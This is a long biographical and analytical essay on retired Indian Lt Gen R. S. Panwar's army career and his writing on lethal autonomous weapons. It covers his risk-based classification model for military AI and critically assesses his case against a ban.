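# Lt Gen R. S. Panwar: Indian Army signals officer and writer on military AI

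## Who is R. S. Panwar, and what did he do in the Indian Army?

Lieutenant General (Dr) Ravindra Singh Panwar is a retired officer of the Corps of Signals, the Indian Army's communications arm. He has a doctorate in computer science and now writes on military technology. His last post was Commandant of the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering (MCTE) at Mhow, in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Readers outside India are most likely to encounter his name in the debate over lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention and may kill people. Panwar argues against banning them.

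Most of Panwar's readers know of his service only from the note that accompanies his essays. The version on *R S Panwar*, his author page at IDSA, a New Delhi defence think tank now called MP-IDSA, is two sentences long. It covers his three decorations, his office as 57th Colonel Commandant of the Corps of Signals, and his post at Mhow. The note in *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022), edited by Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, is almost identical, so the two count as one piece of evidence, and Panwar presumably supplied the wording himself. An alumni profile from his university, a local news report based on an army press release, and some honours lists give more detail. Together they provide a fair outline of his forty-year career but include very few dates.

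R. S. Panwar is easy to confuse with Lieutenant General Y. S. Panwar, another Signals officer who also commanded MCTE, served as a Colonel Commandant and held the Vishisht Seva Medal. Y. S. Panwar joined the corps in 1968 and retired on 28 February 2009, according to *Corps of Signals* (2009), a post on the veterans' blog Report My Signal. R. S. Panwar joined in 1976 and was still serving in 2013. Brigadier Surendra Singh Panwar, an artillery officer, is also a different person.

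### The Corps of Signals and its college

The corps's traditional job is to keep commanders in touch with their troops. It runs radio, line and satellite links and builds the fixed and mobile networks that carry them. Aiyengar (2026), in *From Combat Support to Combat Arm*, lists its newer duties as cyber operations, defending military networks, managing the radio spectrum, and electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's signals and protecting one's own. The army classes the corps as combat support, separate from the infantry, armour and mechanised infantry that engage the enemy directly. Aiyengar, himself a retired lieutenant general, wants the army to reclassify it as a combat arm, so his account of how much now depends on the corps is advocacy, though his list of its duties is less open to dispute.

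Much of his case rests on network-centric warfare, which means linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that they share information quickly. In the older arrangement, as Aiyengar describes it, information and orders came down from higher headquarters, and officers at the front often had to decide late or with outdated intelligence. A network gives the people nearest the enemy the same information as their superiors, so they can act before an opportunity passes. In the Indian Army, signals officers build these links and keep them working under attack, and Panwar did this work for most of his career.

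The corps trains its engineers at MCTE. A speaker biography of Lieutenant General Rajeev Sabherwal, a former commandant, from the Indian software industry association Nasscom lists the college's fields as communications, information technology, cyber security, electronic warfare and emerging technologies. Young officers can also earn full degrees there. Free Press Journal's *Mhow* describes one scheme in which cadets who join straight from school do a year of basic military training at Gaya and then study engineering. They take their commissions after the third year of the degree and finish the fourth as officers. The Pioneer's *mcte organises convocation programme* reports on a class of 33 who received the degree, a B.Tech in IT and telecommunication awarded by Jawaharlal Nehru University. Officers who enter the army as graduates can instead take a postgraduate diploma in information and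 communication technology. Free Press Journal's *24 Officers Graduate From MCTE In MP's Mhow* covers a class in which 24 did so. All three reports concern classes that graduated under later commandants, and there is no public record of what the college taught in Panwar's time there.

### What a Colonel Commandant is

The head of the corps is the Signal Officer-in-Chief, who oversees the army's communications and IT, according to Oneindia's *Signal Corps gets new Officer-in-Chief* (2008). This is a separate post from Colonel Commandant, but one officer can hold both. Major General P. Mohapatra was already a Colonel Commandant when he became Signal Officer-in-Chief.

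Several officers hold the title of Colonel Commandant at once. In March 2009 Report My Signal named Y. S. Panwar as the "Senior Colonel Commandant" and introduced two major generals as the 51st and 52nd Colonels Commandant. The post is filled by election, at least in recent years. Lieutenant General K. H. Gawas, a later head of MCTE, was elected the 67th on 1 January 2021, according to Free Press Journal's *Mhow* (2022).

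A Colonel Commandant appears to have the same role in a corps as the Colonel of the Regiment has in an infantry regiment, though this is an inference from the two titles and from how officers use them. The Colonel of the Regiment is an honorary post that usually goes to the regiment's most senior serving officer. Arunachal24's *Saha handed over the Assam Regiment Reins to Negi* (2017) calls this officer a "father figure" who looks after the welfare of officers and troops.

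"57th" is Panwar's place in a numbered series of Colonels Commandant, which gained fifteen new names between March 2009 and January 2021. He must have been elected during that period. The author notes still described him as the Colonel Commandant in 2022, when the count had already passed 67. They are better read as giving his number than as a claim that he still held the office. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had already called him the "former colonel commandant" when it listed him as a speaker for an event on 31 October 2016. The author notes are the only source for the number, but his university also lists the office.

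### From commission to doctorate

Panwar is the third generation of his family to serve in the army. He trained at the National Defence Academy and the Indian Military Academy and took his commission in the Corps of Signals on 13 June 1976. The date comes from an army press release reported in Oh Meghalaya's *Lt. Gen. Panwar is new commander of 101 Area*.

Panwar earned an M.Tech in 1988 and a PhD in 1992, both in computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. The PhD is the best-documented fact about him because IIT Bombay, which granted it, records it in *Lt. Gen. Dr. Ravindra Singh Panwar*. The institute also gave him its Dr. Deepak K. Merchant Memorial Prize for the best PhD dissertation of 1992. He also holds a master's degree in management from Osmania University in Hyderabad, but its date is unknown.

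Panwar's M.Tech project is the only piece of his engineering that anyone has described. The army sponsored it, and he built a "data concentrator" for mobile tactical networks, which move with troops in the field. A concentrator gathers traffic from several sources onto a shared link. This one used packet switching, which cuts messages into small blocks and sends each separately, so that no single conversation ties up the line. It ran on the real-time operating system iRMX-286, and S. Arunkumar and Rakesh Lal supervised the project. Panwar recalls in the profile that he lived in Colaba, at the southern tip of Bombay, and travelled three and a half hours a day by train, by bus and on foot to attend classes, then worked long hours in a room full of computers and army equipment.

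In an alumni profile, IIT Bombay records that the concentrator technology was formally transferred to Bharat Electronics, a state-owned defence manufacturer, and presents this as a model of cooperation between a university and industry. The profile is a friendly source and covers nothing after the transfer. It is not known whether Bharat Electronics made the concentrator in large numbers or whether field units came to rely on it.

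The profile also leaves out the title of Panwar's doctoral thesis, so it is unclear whether his research concerned artificial intelligence, which he later wrote about. Computer science in 1992 included many other fields, such as networks, databases and operating systems, and his known project was in networks. The doctorate shows that he had research training in computing, but not that he was an AI researcher.

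### Commands and staff posts

The available sources give no dates for the posts Panwar held in the two decades after his PhD. According to a press release in Oh Meghalaya, he commanded a Signal Regiment, then a Signal Group and a Sub Area, and held appointments at the headquarters of Northern Command and at Army Headquarters. He also headed a department at MCTE. IIT Bombay identifies it as the Department of Telematics, a field that combines computing and telecommunications, and says he spent two years there. He attended the National Defence College in New Delhi, which trains senior officers. The university also says his commands in this period dealt with communications, electronic warfare, signals intelligence and logistics. It does not specify which units handled which subjects, so the length of his experience in electronic warfare, on which he later wrote, is unknown.

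By the beginning of 2013 he was the major general in charge of administration at the headquarters of Central Command. He then went to Shillong, in north-east India, as a lieutenant general and General Officer Commanding of 101 Area. Oh Meghalaya reported that he took command on a Monday, in an article datelined 14 January with no year. The year was almost certainly 2013, because 14 January fell on a Monday that year and the article's figure of 37 years' service fits a man who joined in mid-1976.

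Troops from 101 Area were the first to enter Dacca, now Dhaka, in the 1971 war that created Bangladesh. The command now works mostly on supply. Lokmat Times' *Lt Gen Sanjay Malik assumes command of 101 Area in Meghalaya's Shillong* (2023) reported that it provides logistic support to every army formation and unit in the north-east. According to IIT Bombay, it also has some security duties there and along the Bangladesh border. This was Panwar's largest recorded command outside the college. The sources don't record him leading infantry or armour in battle. His direct knowledge of war comes from running networks and supply, which is relevant when he writes about how commanders choose targets.

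Panwar's final appointment, according to both author notes, was as head of MCTE, and IIT Bombay wrote its profile while he held that post. No source gives the dates. Lieutenant General Rajesh Pant had held the post before him. An investiture list in GServants' *President Confers Gallantry and Distinguished Service Awards* places Pant at the college, and the Indian Army's *Honours and Awards* (2015) lists him as retired by 23 January 2015. If Panwar directly succeeded Pant, he took over between January 2013 and January 2015, but someone else may have held the post in between.

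He seems to have retired in 2016, though this is also a guess. His name appears in the Republic Day honours list of 26 January 2016 without the word "retired", which appears with other names on the list. By that October he was a "former" Colonel Commandant, but an officer could presumably give up that honorary title before leaving the army. The author page at MP-IDSA, where an article of his appeared in January 2018, lists him as retired.

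### What the medals are for

The letters after Panwar's name stand for three awards. The highest is the Ati Vishisht Seva Medal (AVSM), which India gives for "distinguished service of an exceptional order", according to the Indian Coast Guard's *Ati Vishisht Seva Medal*. The Vishisht Seva Medal (VSM), whose Hindi name means distinguished service, is one grade lower. The Sena Medal (SM), or army medal, is given for either gallantry or distinguished service, and the Indian Army lists the two groups of recipients separately. Panwar received his for distinguished service.

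No formal citation has been found for any of the three awards, but IIT Bombay gives reasons for two. He received the VSM in 1991 for the data concentrator, along with a cash award from the Department of Defence Production. He received the Sena Medal in 2013 for improvements to the army's wide area networks in Jammu and Kashmir, where the army was conducting active operations and wanted to move towards network-centric working. He probably did that work while at Northern Command, whose territory includes the region and whose commander gave him a commendation card, but this isn't stated in either account.

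He received the AVSM in 2016. He is listed first among the 29 army recipients in Bharat Rakshak's *2016 Republic day special* (2016), a copy of the honours list that a member of a defence discussion forum posted. The official list has not been found, but the copy is consistent with the other evidence. It shows him already holding the SM and VSM, and the army's own AVSM list from the year before does not include him.

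These honours are respectable but fairly common. For Republic Day 2026 the President approved 56 AVSMs, 43 Sena Medals for distinguished service and 135 VSMs, according to PIB, the government's press office. All 29 army officers on the 2016 AVSM list were generals, so that medal reflects seniority more than any single achievement. Panwar's VSM is more revealing, because he received it about fifteen years into his service for a piece of equipment he had built as a student. Among the army's VSM recipients in 2015 and 2016, nobody ranked below lieutenant colonel, and most were brigadiers or generals.

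### What nobody has published

Public accounts of Panwar's service don't include the names or numbers of the Signal Regiment, Signal Group and Sub Area he commanded, or the dates of those commands. They also give no dates for his promotions, his two years in the Department of Telematics, or his staff posts at Northern Command and Army Headquarters. The only recorded work from those staff posts is the network improvements in Jammu and Kashmir. There is no record of anything he changed at MCTE as its commandant, which would be useful to know because he later proposed that the college lead the army's work on AI. The accounts include no mention of artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons, so if he worked on either in uniform, that work has not been made public.

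## How did he come to write about military technology and AI?

Panwar's first known articles, from 2015 and 2016, are about network-centric warfare and information operations, both close to a signals officer's daily work. His first known appearance in the debate on autonomous weapons was at a panel in Washington in October 2016, and by 2018 AI was his main subject. Since 2022 his known work has centred on a scheme for ranking military AI systems by risk. No statement by Panwar explaining the change of subject has been found, so the best evidence is the order of his work.

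### Two articles in an army journal

"NCW: Concepts and Challenges" appeared in the Winter 2015 issue of The Army War College Journal, and "Information Operations: Concepts and Way Forward" followed in Summer 2016. NCW stands for network-centric warfare. Information operations is a looser term that usually covers cyber attack, electronic warfare and efforts to influence what an enemy believes.

Panwar was almost certainly still serving when the first article came out. It is less clear whether he was still serving when the second came out, because he seems to have retired during 2016 and the month is unknown.

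He was still using the network idea eight years later, in a chapter for *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), edited by Jan Maarten Schraagen, where he sorted AI weapons partly by where their decisions happen. A tank or an armed drone senses, decides and fires on one platform. A network-centric weapon links sensors, decision-makers and launchers in different places. Panwar thinks a mobile platform that acts alone is hard for people to control, while a large network of AI components becomes too complex.

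### The Washington panel of October 2016

On 31 October 2016, Panwar joined a session called "Autonomy and Counter-autonomy in Military Operations" at an event run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Carnegie Mellon University. The event was the first half of a two-city colloquium on digital governance and security.

David Brumley, who directed Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, introduced the subject, and George Perkovich, the Carnegie Endowment's vice president for studies, moderated. The panel was Panwar's first known public appearance on the subject. The other panellists were Daniel Reisner, a partner in an Israeli law firm who had once headed the Israeli military's international law department, and Mary Wareham, who led advocacy on arms at Human Rights Watch. Wareham also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international movement that had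 been pressing for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 and that Panwar would later argue against.

Carnegie posted video of both panels, but no transcript has been found, so Panwar's remarks are unconfirmed. They cannot be assumed to match his 2018 views. The colloquium was meant to bring together policy experts from Carnegie's international network and technical experts from Carnegie Mellon. Panwar presumably came as one of the policy experts, although he has a doctorate in computer science.

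### Future Wars

Panwar's website, Future Wars, was running by January 2018, when it carried a series on cyberspace. Its start date is undocumented, but it may go back to 2017. In his 2024 chapter, Panwar cites two of his own works from 2017, one for a division of warfare into kinetic, cyber, electromagnetic and cognitive kinds, and the other for his account of network-centric weapons. Neither matches any known printed article of his, so they most likely appeared on the website.

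It is also unclear whether the posts are drafts of his printed work, reprints of it or separate pieces, and whether he still updates the site. Posts on a personal website are good evidence of what Panwar thought on a given date, but no outside editor had to approve them.

### 2018 and 2019: one title, three publications

Three of Panwar's works have the main title "Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations". The earliest, subtitled "Technology, Ethics and the Indian Perspective", is a comment that IDSA published on 31 January 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (2018), Panwar wrote that AI and robotics had reached an inflection point after "decades of false starts" and were advancing fast enough to bring about a new revolution in military affairs, meaning a change in technology that alters how armies fight.

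He was writing when many others in India were taking up the subject. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) dates India's official and professional discussion of machine intelligence to the 2010s. Its list of places where officers and researchers published on the subject includes three that have published Panwar: the journal of the United Service Institution of India (USI), a defence institution in New Delhi, and two think tanks, IDSA and the Observer Research Foundation (ORF).

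The second work is the monograph that USI published in mid-2018, subtitled "A Raging Debate and Way Forward for the Indian Armed Forces". According to USI's description, *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, the first part covers the international dispute over lethal autonomous weapons, and the second covers India's readiness and what the country should do about it. The description is promotional, but it shows how much further the monograph went than a short web comment. Panwar could also cover newer events, such as the task force on military AI that the Ministry of Defence set up in February 2018, just after the IDSA comment. He later cited page 38 of the monograph as his source on the task force. He also wrote a chapter in USI's Strategic Yearbook 2018.

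The third is a 2019 article in the USI Journal. Its subtitle is almost the same as that of the IDSA comment, which suggests a reprint or revision, though confirming this would require comparing the two texts. Samyak Rai Leekha, Pulkit Mohan and Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan cited the article in the closing essay of the ORF volume *Future Warfare and Technology*. This is only weak evidence that other Indian analysts were reading him, because Rajagopalan edited the volume and Panwar had a chapter in it.

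### The ORF chapter and the turn to risk

That chapter, "AI and the Rise of Autonomous Weapons", is an eleven-page survey in the volume Rajagopalan edited. The book is dated 2022, though ORF seems to have put the file online in April 2023. Panwar defines AI and degrees of autonomy, describes weapons already in service, compares American, Chinese and Indian programmes, and summarises the talks at the United Nations. Much of the chapter explains the basics for readers new to the field.

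His background as a network engineer shows in how he explains AI. He starts from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model of how a fighter makes decisions, and translates it into a chain from sensor to decision-maker to shooter. He then shows how AI can be used at each link, to help sensors identify targets, rank the targets for the person or machine that decides, and guide the missile after launch.

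The newest part, near the end, is Panwar's proposal to regulate military AI by risk. He argues that a single set of rules would be too lax for the most dangerous systems and needlessly strict for the rest. He illustrates the idea with a five-level hierarchy, with autonomous nuclear weapons at the top because he considers their risk unacceptable. Swarms and other fully autonomous weapons come next, followed by defensive and semi-autonomous weapons, software that helps commanders make critical decisions, and applications for maintenance and logistics. Controls would range from a complete ban at the top to varying degrees of testing, review and oversight below it.

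### The full model

Panwar developed this sketch into a method for the 2024 book, which grew out of a workshop that the Dutch Ministry of Defence held in Amsterdam on 31 October and 1 November 2022. Thirty academic experts and twenty-five people from government, industry and research institutes attended. The organisers then invited the academics to write chapters, which they did in the first half of 2023. Panwar was presumably there, since the book's contributors are said to have spent two days discussing one another's work. The book lists him as "Ravi Panwar", so a search for his usual initials can miss it.

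The method classifies each weapon by five properties:

- whether it is a single platform, a network or a swarm
- whether it is semi-autonomous, fully autonomous or still learning after it enters service
- whether it is non-lethal, lethal or designed to seek out people
- whether it can be used to attack or only to defend
- whether it is nuclear

These values can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 ways. Panwar reduces these combinations to ten classes of weapon, because some properties outweigh others. For example, a fully autonomous weapon is normally high-risk, but a purely defensive role lowers the risk to medium and a nuclear warhead raises it to unacceptable. Two more classes cover decision-support software.

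Panwar also added to the top level. In the ORF chapter, his only example of an unacceptable weapon was an autonomous nuclear one. In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, he adds fully autonomous weapons that go on learning in the field, because they can turn into something nobody has tested, and fully autonomous weapons that hunt people. He argues for a ban on all three. This changed his position on banning autonomous weapons. By 2023 he still opposed a general ban but supported a partial one.

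He tried the scheme on more than 25 weapons in service or at the prototype stage, and on seven notional or generic ones. This was a desk exercise based on public information, so it can show that the categories are usable but not that the ranking is right. Panwar himself points out that an outsider often cannot tell how autonomous a weapon is, and that its owner may be able to change the setting in software. Only the developer or user would know a system's true level, so one country would have trouble checking another's classification.

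The model also covers only weapons that act physically on land, at sea, in the air or in space, and only their use in armed conflict. Panwar excludes cyber and electromagnetic weapons, which are closest to the work of his own corps.

### Whose model is it?

In the ORF chapter, Panwar describes the hierarchy as a pioneering model that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, was then developing. In the 2024 book, he presents it as his chapter's main contribution. *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (Shanahan, 2024) offers a way to reconcile these accounts. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, credits Panwar with the original model. He says participants from several countries refined it in a series of "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks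 that do not commit governments. Both men took part.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva was probably involved in those talks. Shanahan calls Eric Richardson, president of a Geneva non-profit called INHR, their "co-host", which implies a second host. Shanahan's list of the participants' backgrounds (military, diplomatic, intelligence, weapon design and legal) also matches, almost word for word, the list in the centre's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, a draft produced after two years of consultation. That consultation included American and Chinese participants and a delegation from Europe and Latin America. India isn't mentioned, so Panwar may have joined a later or parallel round. Most likely, he drafted the model and the group then worked on it, but how much the others changed is undocumented.

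Panwar, Shanahan and Richardson presented the model in February 2023 at the first global summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork and Iben Yde of the Royal Danish Defence College were on the same panel.

Shanahan's version of the model is more permissive than Panwar's. His clearest example of an unacceptable system is AI that replaces human judgment in deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and he says that lethal weapons which keep learning "could" also be unacceptable. He does not list weapons that hunt people, and he would normally place other lethal autonomous systems in the two permitted levels. His scheme, though based on Panwar's, might therefore allow a machine that Panwar would ban. Shanahan's support shows that the model has backing outside India, but he helped to refine it and is hardly an independent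 judge. No government is known to have adopted the model.

### Fellow, speaker or contributor

The United Service Institution of India (USI) is the only think tank with which Panwar has a documented affiliation. *Mitigation of Risks in AI-Enabled Military Systems*, an undated report of a panel discussion at USI, lists him as a "Distinguished Fellow", and the 2024 book also gives USI as his affiliation. It is unclear when the fellowship began, so he may not have held it when USI published the monograph in 2018.

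According to the same report, he is part of a five-member team of experts working under INHR. The other members are the four people who appeared with him in The Hague. United Service Institution of India staff credit the team with steering the Track II dialogue between experts from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and India for two years. This makes Panwar an organiser of the talks as well as a participant, though it doesn't show that he held a post at INHR.

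His other links are looser. MP-IDSA's author page for him lists only the 2018 comment and mentions no fellowship. ORF identifies several contributors to its volume as its own staff or fellows, but lists only army posts for Panwar. He contributed to both, and to The Army War College Journal, and was a guest speaker at Carnegie. He credited the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue with work on the risk model, but no source describes him as a staff member there.

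### Activity since 2024

Panwar's latest dated publication is his chapter in the 2024 book, written in the first half of 2023. In April 2024 Shanahan wrote that he and Panwar "participate" in the Track II dialogues. The USI panel took place after the February 2023 summit, possibly after April 2024. No article, post or talk by Panwar dated 2025 or 2026 has been found.

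## What does he argue about autonomous weapons, and does the argument hold?

In the first part of his 2018 monograph, Panwar argues that an army may let a weapon choose and attack individual targets if a commander has already decided what kind of target it may attack. He opposes a ban on such weapons and prefers an international convention that regulates them. His argument is strongest for attacks on tanks and similar equipment far from civilians. It is weaker against a ban, because his main objection, that nobody could verify compliance, also applies to his convention.

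### Three imagined attacks

Panwar tests his view on three cases. In the first, a commander sends a swarm of armed drones against enemy tanks in 100 square kilometres of desert. In the second, a weapon strikes a logistics target. In the third, a weapon attacks terrorists meeting among civilians. He would allow autonomous weapons against the tanks and the logistics target, but not against the terrorists.

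International humanitarian law requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians (distinction) and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality). A tank in open desert is easy to recognise and may have no civilians near it, but a terrorist at a meeting can look like everyone else there. In the second case, an autonomous weapon would have to work out who people are from how they behave, then weigh the lives of bystanders against the value of the target.

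Panwar considers the desert attack permissible because of what he calls "group select". Before launch, the commander chooses a set of targets, in this case the tanks in a marked area. The drones then find the tanks and select which ones to hit. On this view, a human has made the choice that matters, and the machine only decides the details.

The same weapon can be acceptable in a desert and indiscriminate in a city, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that its recognition software correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In a desert with 50 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would flag 47 or 48 tanks and probably no civilian vehicles. In a city with 5 military vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, the same software would flag about 5 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about four-fifths of its targets would be civilian.

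Panwar accepts this. In his chapter for *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, he writes that proper rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may use force, would stop an army from using a desert anti-tank weapon to find terrorists among civilians. He compares the weapon to heavy artillery, which a responsible force would not fire at an occupied apartment building to drive terrorists out. The safeguard is therefore the commander's restraint, and it would fail if the weapon passed to someone without it.

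The logistics strike is more complicated than it looks. If the target is a fixed depot, the commander can supply its coordinates, which leaves the weapon little to decide. A supply convoy is harder, since military lorries can resemble civilian ones and may have civilian drivers. In both cases, civilians can arrive between launch and impact. Someone watching the site could call off the strike, but a weapon relying on a description written an hour earlier might not detect the change.

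### How common is the empty desert?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, called scenarios of this kind "narrowly defined constructs". The objection is that anyone can invent a case in which a machine does no harm, while the law has to cover messier ones. Panwar replies that such attacks are the norm in conventional war, where regular armies fight each other.

He has some support. Sameer Patil, another contributor to the volume edited by Rajagopalan, argues that high-intensity warfare between states has returned, citing examples that include Ukraine and the tension between India and China. India also has a long desert border with Pakistan. But the war in Ukraine has been fought in towns as well as open country, and conventional armies can't always choose to fight on empty ground.

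Panwar's own survey of weapons in the same volume also includes examples that don't resemble his tank battle in an empty desert. One is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that, according to a UN report, hunted down fighters in Libya's civil war in 2020 without human direction. Another is Israel's use of drone swarms in Gaza in 2021. His scenario is common enough that the law should deal with it, but it doesn't represent most of the places where armies will want to use these weapons.

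Even in the desert, the law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. They are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), and an attacker who recognises this, or should, must not attack them. A disabled tank with a wounded crew still looks like a tank, so software trained only to find tanks would still treat it as a target.

Panwar mentions this objection in the 2022 chapter, where he reports that supporters of a ban doubt a machine can reliably recognise wounded combatants. Yet in the 2024 chapter he describes the main purpose of humanitarian law as protecting innocent civilians, which largely overlooks the tank crews.

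Group select can be partly defended by comparison with artillery. Crews firing from twenty kilometres away cannot see a white flag either, and they may still lawfully fire. The enemy's wounded may be no worse off if drones replace an artillery barrage, but if drones replace a gunner who was watching the tank through a sight, the wounded lose the one person who might have held fire. Group select is therefore easier to defend as a replacement for artillery, and Panwar's scenario doesn't settle which of the two the swarm would replace.

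### What the commander controls

Much of the international argument concerns "meaningful human control", but governments and campaigners have not agreed on what it requires. Panwar describes two positions in the 2022 chapter. Human rights groups want a person to control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", which it takes to include the decisions people make throughout a weapon's development and use.

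Group select easily fits the American position. Whether it meets the stricter test depends on how attacks are counted. If a commander sends thirty drones against thirty tanks, Panwar can call this one attack under human control, while Human Rights Watch could call it thirty attacks, none of which a person approved.

In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Panwar blames part of the dispute on the word "select". It could mean that the machine draws up its own list of targets, which he thinks no responsible state would want, or that it uses its sensors to find things matching a description a human wrote. Panwar and the American and Dutch governments use the second, narrower definition.

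He then reworks group select into two kinds of target description. An explicit description picks out particular targets, such as a building at a known location or a radar with a unique electronic signature. A parameterised description gives properties, such as "enemy tanks in a given area", and comes with a time limit. The desert swarm would come under the second kind. Panwar now also sets an outer limit. He thinks a weapon set to attack any enemy tank in the battlespace would have too much freedom, even though the technology may be within reach.

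His test for a responsible description is that the weapon must destroy the targets the human meant it to destroy and must never identify an unintended target unless it malfunctions. This test is much stricter than it first appears, because recognition software works on probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. No weapon that relies on it can pass unless those mistakes count as malfunctions, in which case every such weapon passes.

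Panwar has also become more sceptical of human supervision. Militaries often distinguish weapons that act alone from "human on the loop" weapons, which act while a person watches and can step in. His 2022 chapter kept this distinction, but his 2024 chapter treats both kinds as fully autonomous because a supervisor would struggle to intervene in a fast and unpredictable battle. This is one of his more useful points, because the makers of such weapons might otherwise cite human supervision as a reassurance.

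### Autonomy without AI

Panwar argues in the monograph that autonomy is a continuum and doesn't have to involve AI. A weapon may fly itself, find a target, track it and attack it, and people may be more involved in some of these tasks than in others. His example of autonomy without AI is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks enemy radars by crashing into them. According to the 2022 chapter, the Harpy has been in service since at least the early 1990s. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, dates from 1978.

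These examples make a ban hard to draft. A treaty against autonomous weapons could outlaw equipment that navies have relied on for decades, but one against AI weapons would not cover the Harpy.

But lawmakers can draw a line on a continuum, as they do with speed limits, and Panwar draws lines of his own in his later risk model. The Harpy's long service is also weak evidence about newer weapons. It targets radars, which emit signals that a fairly simple machine can match, while a newer weapon may have to tell a soldier from a farmer, which is a different kind of problem.

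### Keeping AI away from the decision

To deal with the unpredictability of AI, Panwar proposes isolating the parts of a weapon that learn and keeping the "decide" step under "human/ algorithmic control". In a weapon built this way, a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) might label an object as a tank. The weapon would fire only if ordinary code with fixed rules then confirmed that the object was inside the permitted area, that the time limit had not passed and that the network's confidence score for the label was high enough.

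Engineers can inspect and test fixed rules far more thoroughly than a neural network. The design could therefore give good assurance about where and when the weapon attacks, if its navigation works, but it gives much less assurance about what it attacks. If the network labels a bus as a tank with high confidence, the rules will allow an attack on the bus.

The phrase "human/ algorithmic control" also equates two very different things. A person deciding whether to fire can notice something the designers never considered. An algorithm applies a general judgement that its programmers made months or years earlier, which may be good enough for shooting down a missile but isn't human control.

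The ban he later proposed on weapons that keep learning in service would address only part of the problem. In the 2024 chapter he calls only these weapons "unpredictable" and believes that strict testing can keep other AI weapons within bounds. Yet he also describes dangers there that remain when a weapon stops learning. An enemy may have poisoned the training data. The developers may not know how the system reaches its answers. The system may also be "brittle", meaning that it works well in usual cases but fails badly in unusual ones.

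### As predictable as a self-driving car?

In 2018, Panwar forecast that autonomous weapons would be as predictable as self-driving cars. There is now enough evidence about the cars to test the comparison.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has published analyses in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These are the company's own studies, but they support Panwar's important claim that a machine can handle a crowded, changing environment more safely than most people do.

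The same article reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after several cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The cars' low crash rate had not enabled anyone to foresee this mistake. Reliability is different from predictability, and a commander needs a weapon to have both.

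Both cars made the same error, which matters for swarms. Vehicles running the same software can all make the same mistake, while human drivers tend to make different ones. A swarm that mistakes one refugee's tractor for a military vehicle may misidentify every tractor in the column.

Waymo also learned how safe its cars were by driving them on the roads where they would work, but an army cannot collect millions of miles of experience in a war it has not yet fought. It has to rely on trials, which may not resemble the battlefield closely enough. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists undetected failures in real-world use among the main risks of AI weapons, and attributes them to gaps in testing and to people trusting the software too much.

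The tow truck in Phoenix confused Waymo's cars by accident, but an opposing army has every reason to confuse a weapon deliberately. It can find out what the weapon's sensors look for, then use dummy tanks to make drones strike worthless targets, or disguise real tanks as something harmless. Each success makes the weapon's past performance a worse guide to what it will do next, because the enemy is changing the conditions that produced that performance.

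In Panwar's favour, an empty desert is simpler than a city street, and an attacking drone that is unsure can usually hold its fire, much as a car can pull over. The comparison with self-driving cars is therefore fairly good for a short attack on distinctive equipment in open country, before the enemy has had time to adapt, but poor for a long campaign or a populated area. Waymo's crash record also doesn't measure how often a weapon would identify the right target.

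### The case against a ban

Panwar's main argument against a ban on autonomous weapons is practical. Suppose a drone finds a tank and waits for a human to approve the attack. Removing the approval step is trivial, and nobody watching the strike could tell whether the drone had needed approval. A country could therefore sign a ban, keep its drones and switch off the approval step when war came.

His own examples support this. The Kargu-2's manufacturer denied that the drone could do what the UN report described, and Panwar leaves the matter open. He also lists Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as an autonomous nuclear weapon, but says it is unclear how autonomous it is. Shanahan, who uses a version of the same risk model, wrote in 2024 that he knew of no AI-enabled weapon, in service or in development, that belonged in the model's most dangerous class.

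This argument works just as well against the convention Panwar wants instead. If inspectors can't tell whether a human approved an attack, they can't confirm that a state has followed a rule requiring approval. They would have similar difficulty with the partial ban he later supported, since continued learning is also a matter of software. To prefer regulation, he needs another reason to think states would obey rules more readily than a prohibition.

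One possible reason is that states can apply rules to themselves. Shanahan describes a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Other countries could copy this without letting foreign inspectors examine their code. But he presents the risk model as voluntary self-regulation, which restrains only states that are willing to follow it.

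An unverifiable ban can also do some good. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale, but no government now openly claims to have biological weapons, and companies can't advertise them at arms fairs. A ban on autonomous weapons might similarly limit sales, training and open military planning, even if it didn't stop a government determined to cheat.

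Panwar relies heavily on the good faith of armed forces. In the 2024 chapter he assumes that militaries intend to use AI weapons responsibly, so regulators can concentrate on malfunctions. He argues that military values protect civilians more than fear of breaking the law does, and that soldiers' lives matter too, which is a reason to let machines take some of their risks. These are fair points about a disciplined army, but they are less helpful with an army that targets civilians on purpose.

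He also leaves terrorists out of the risk model, though he concedes that a swarm built for legitimate use in war could be very dangerous if the technology spread to them. His desert scenario involves a swarm. A full case against a ban would have to weigh the swarm's usefulness to armies against the chance that others obtain it, which Panwar treats as a separate problem.
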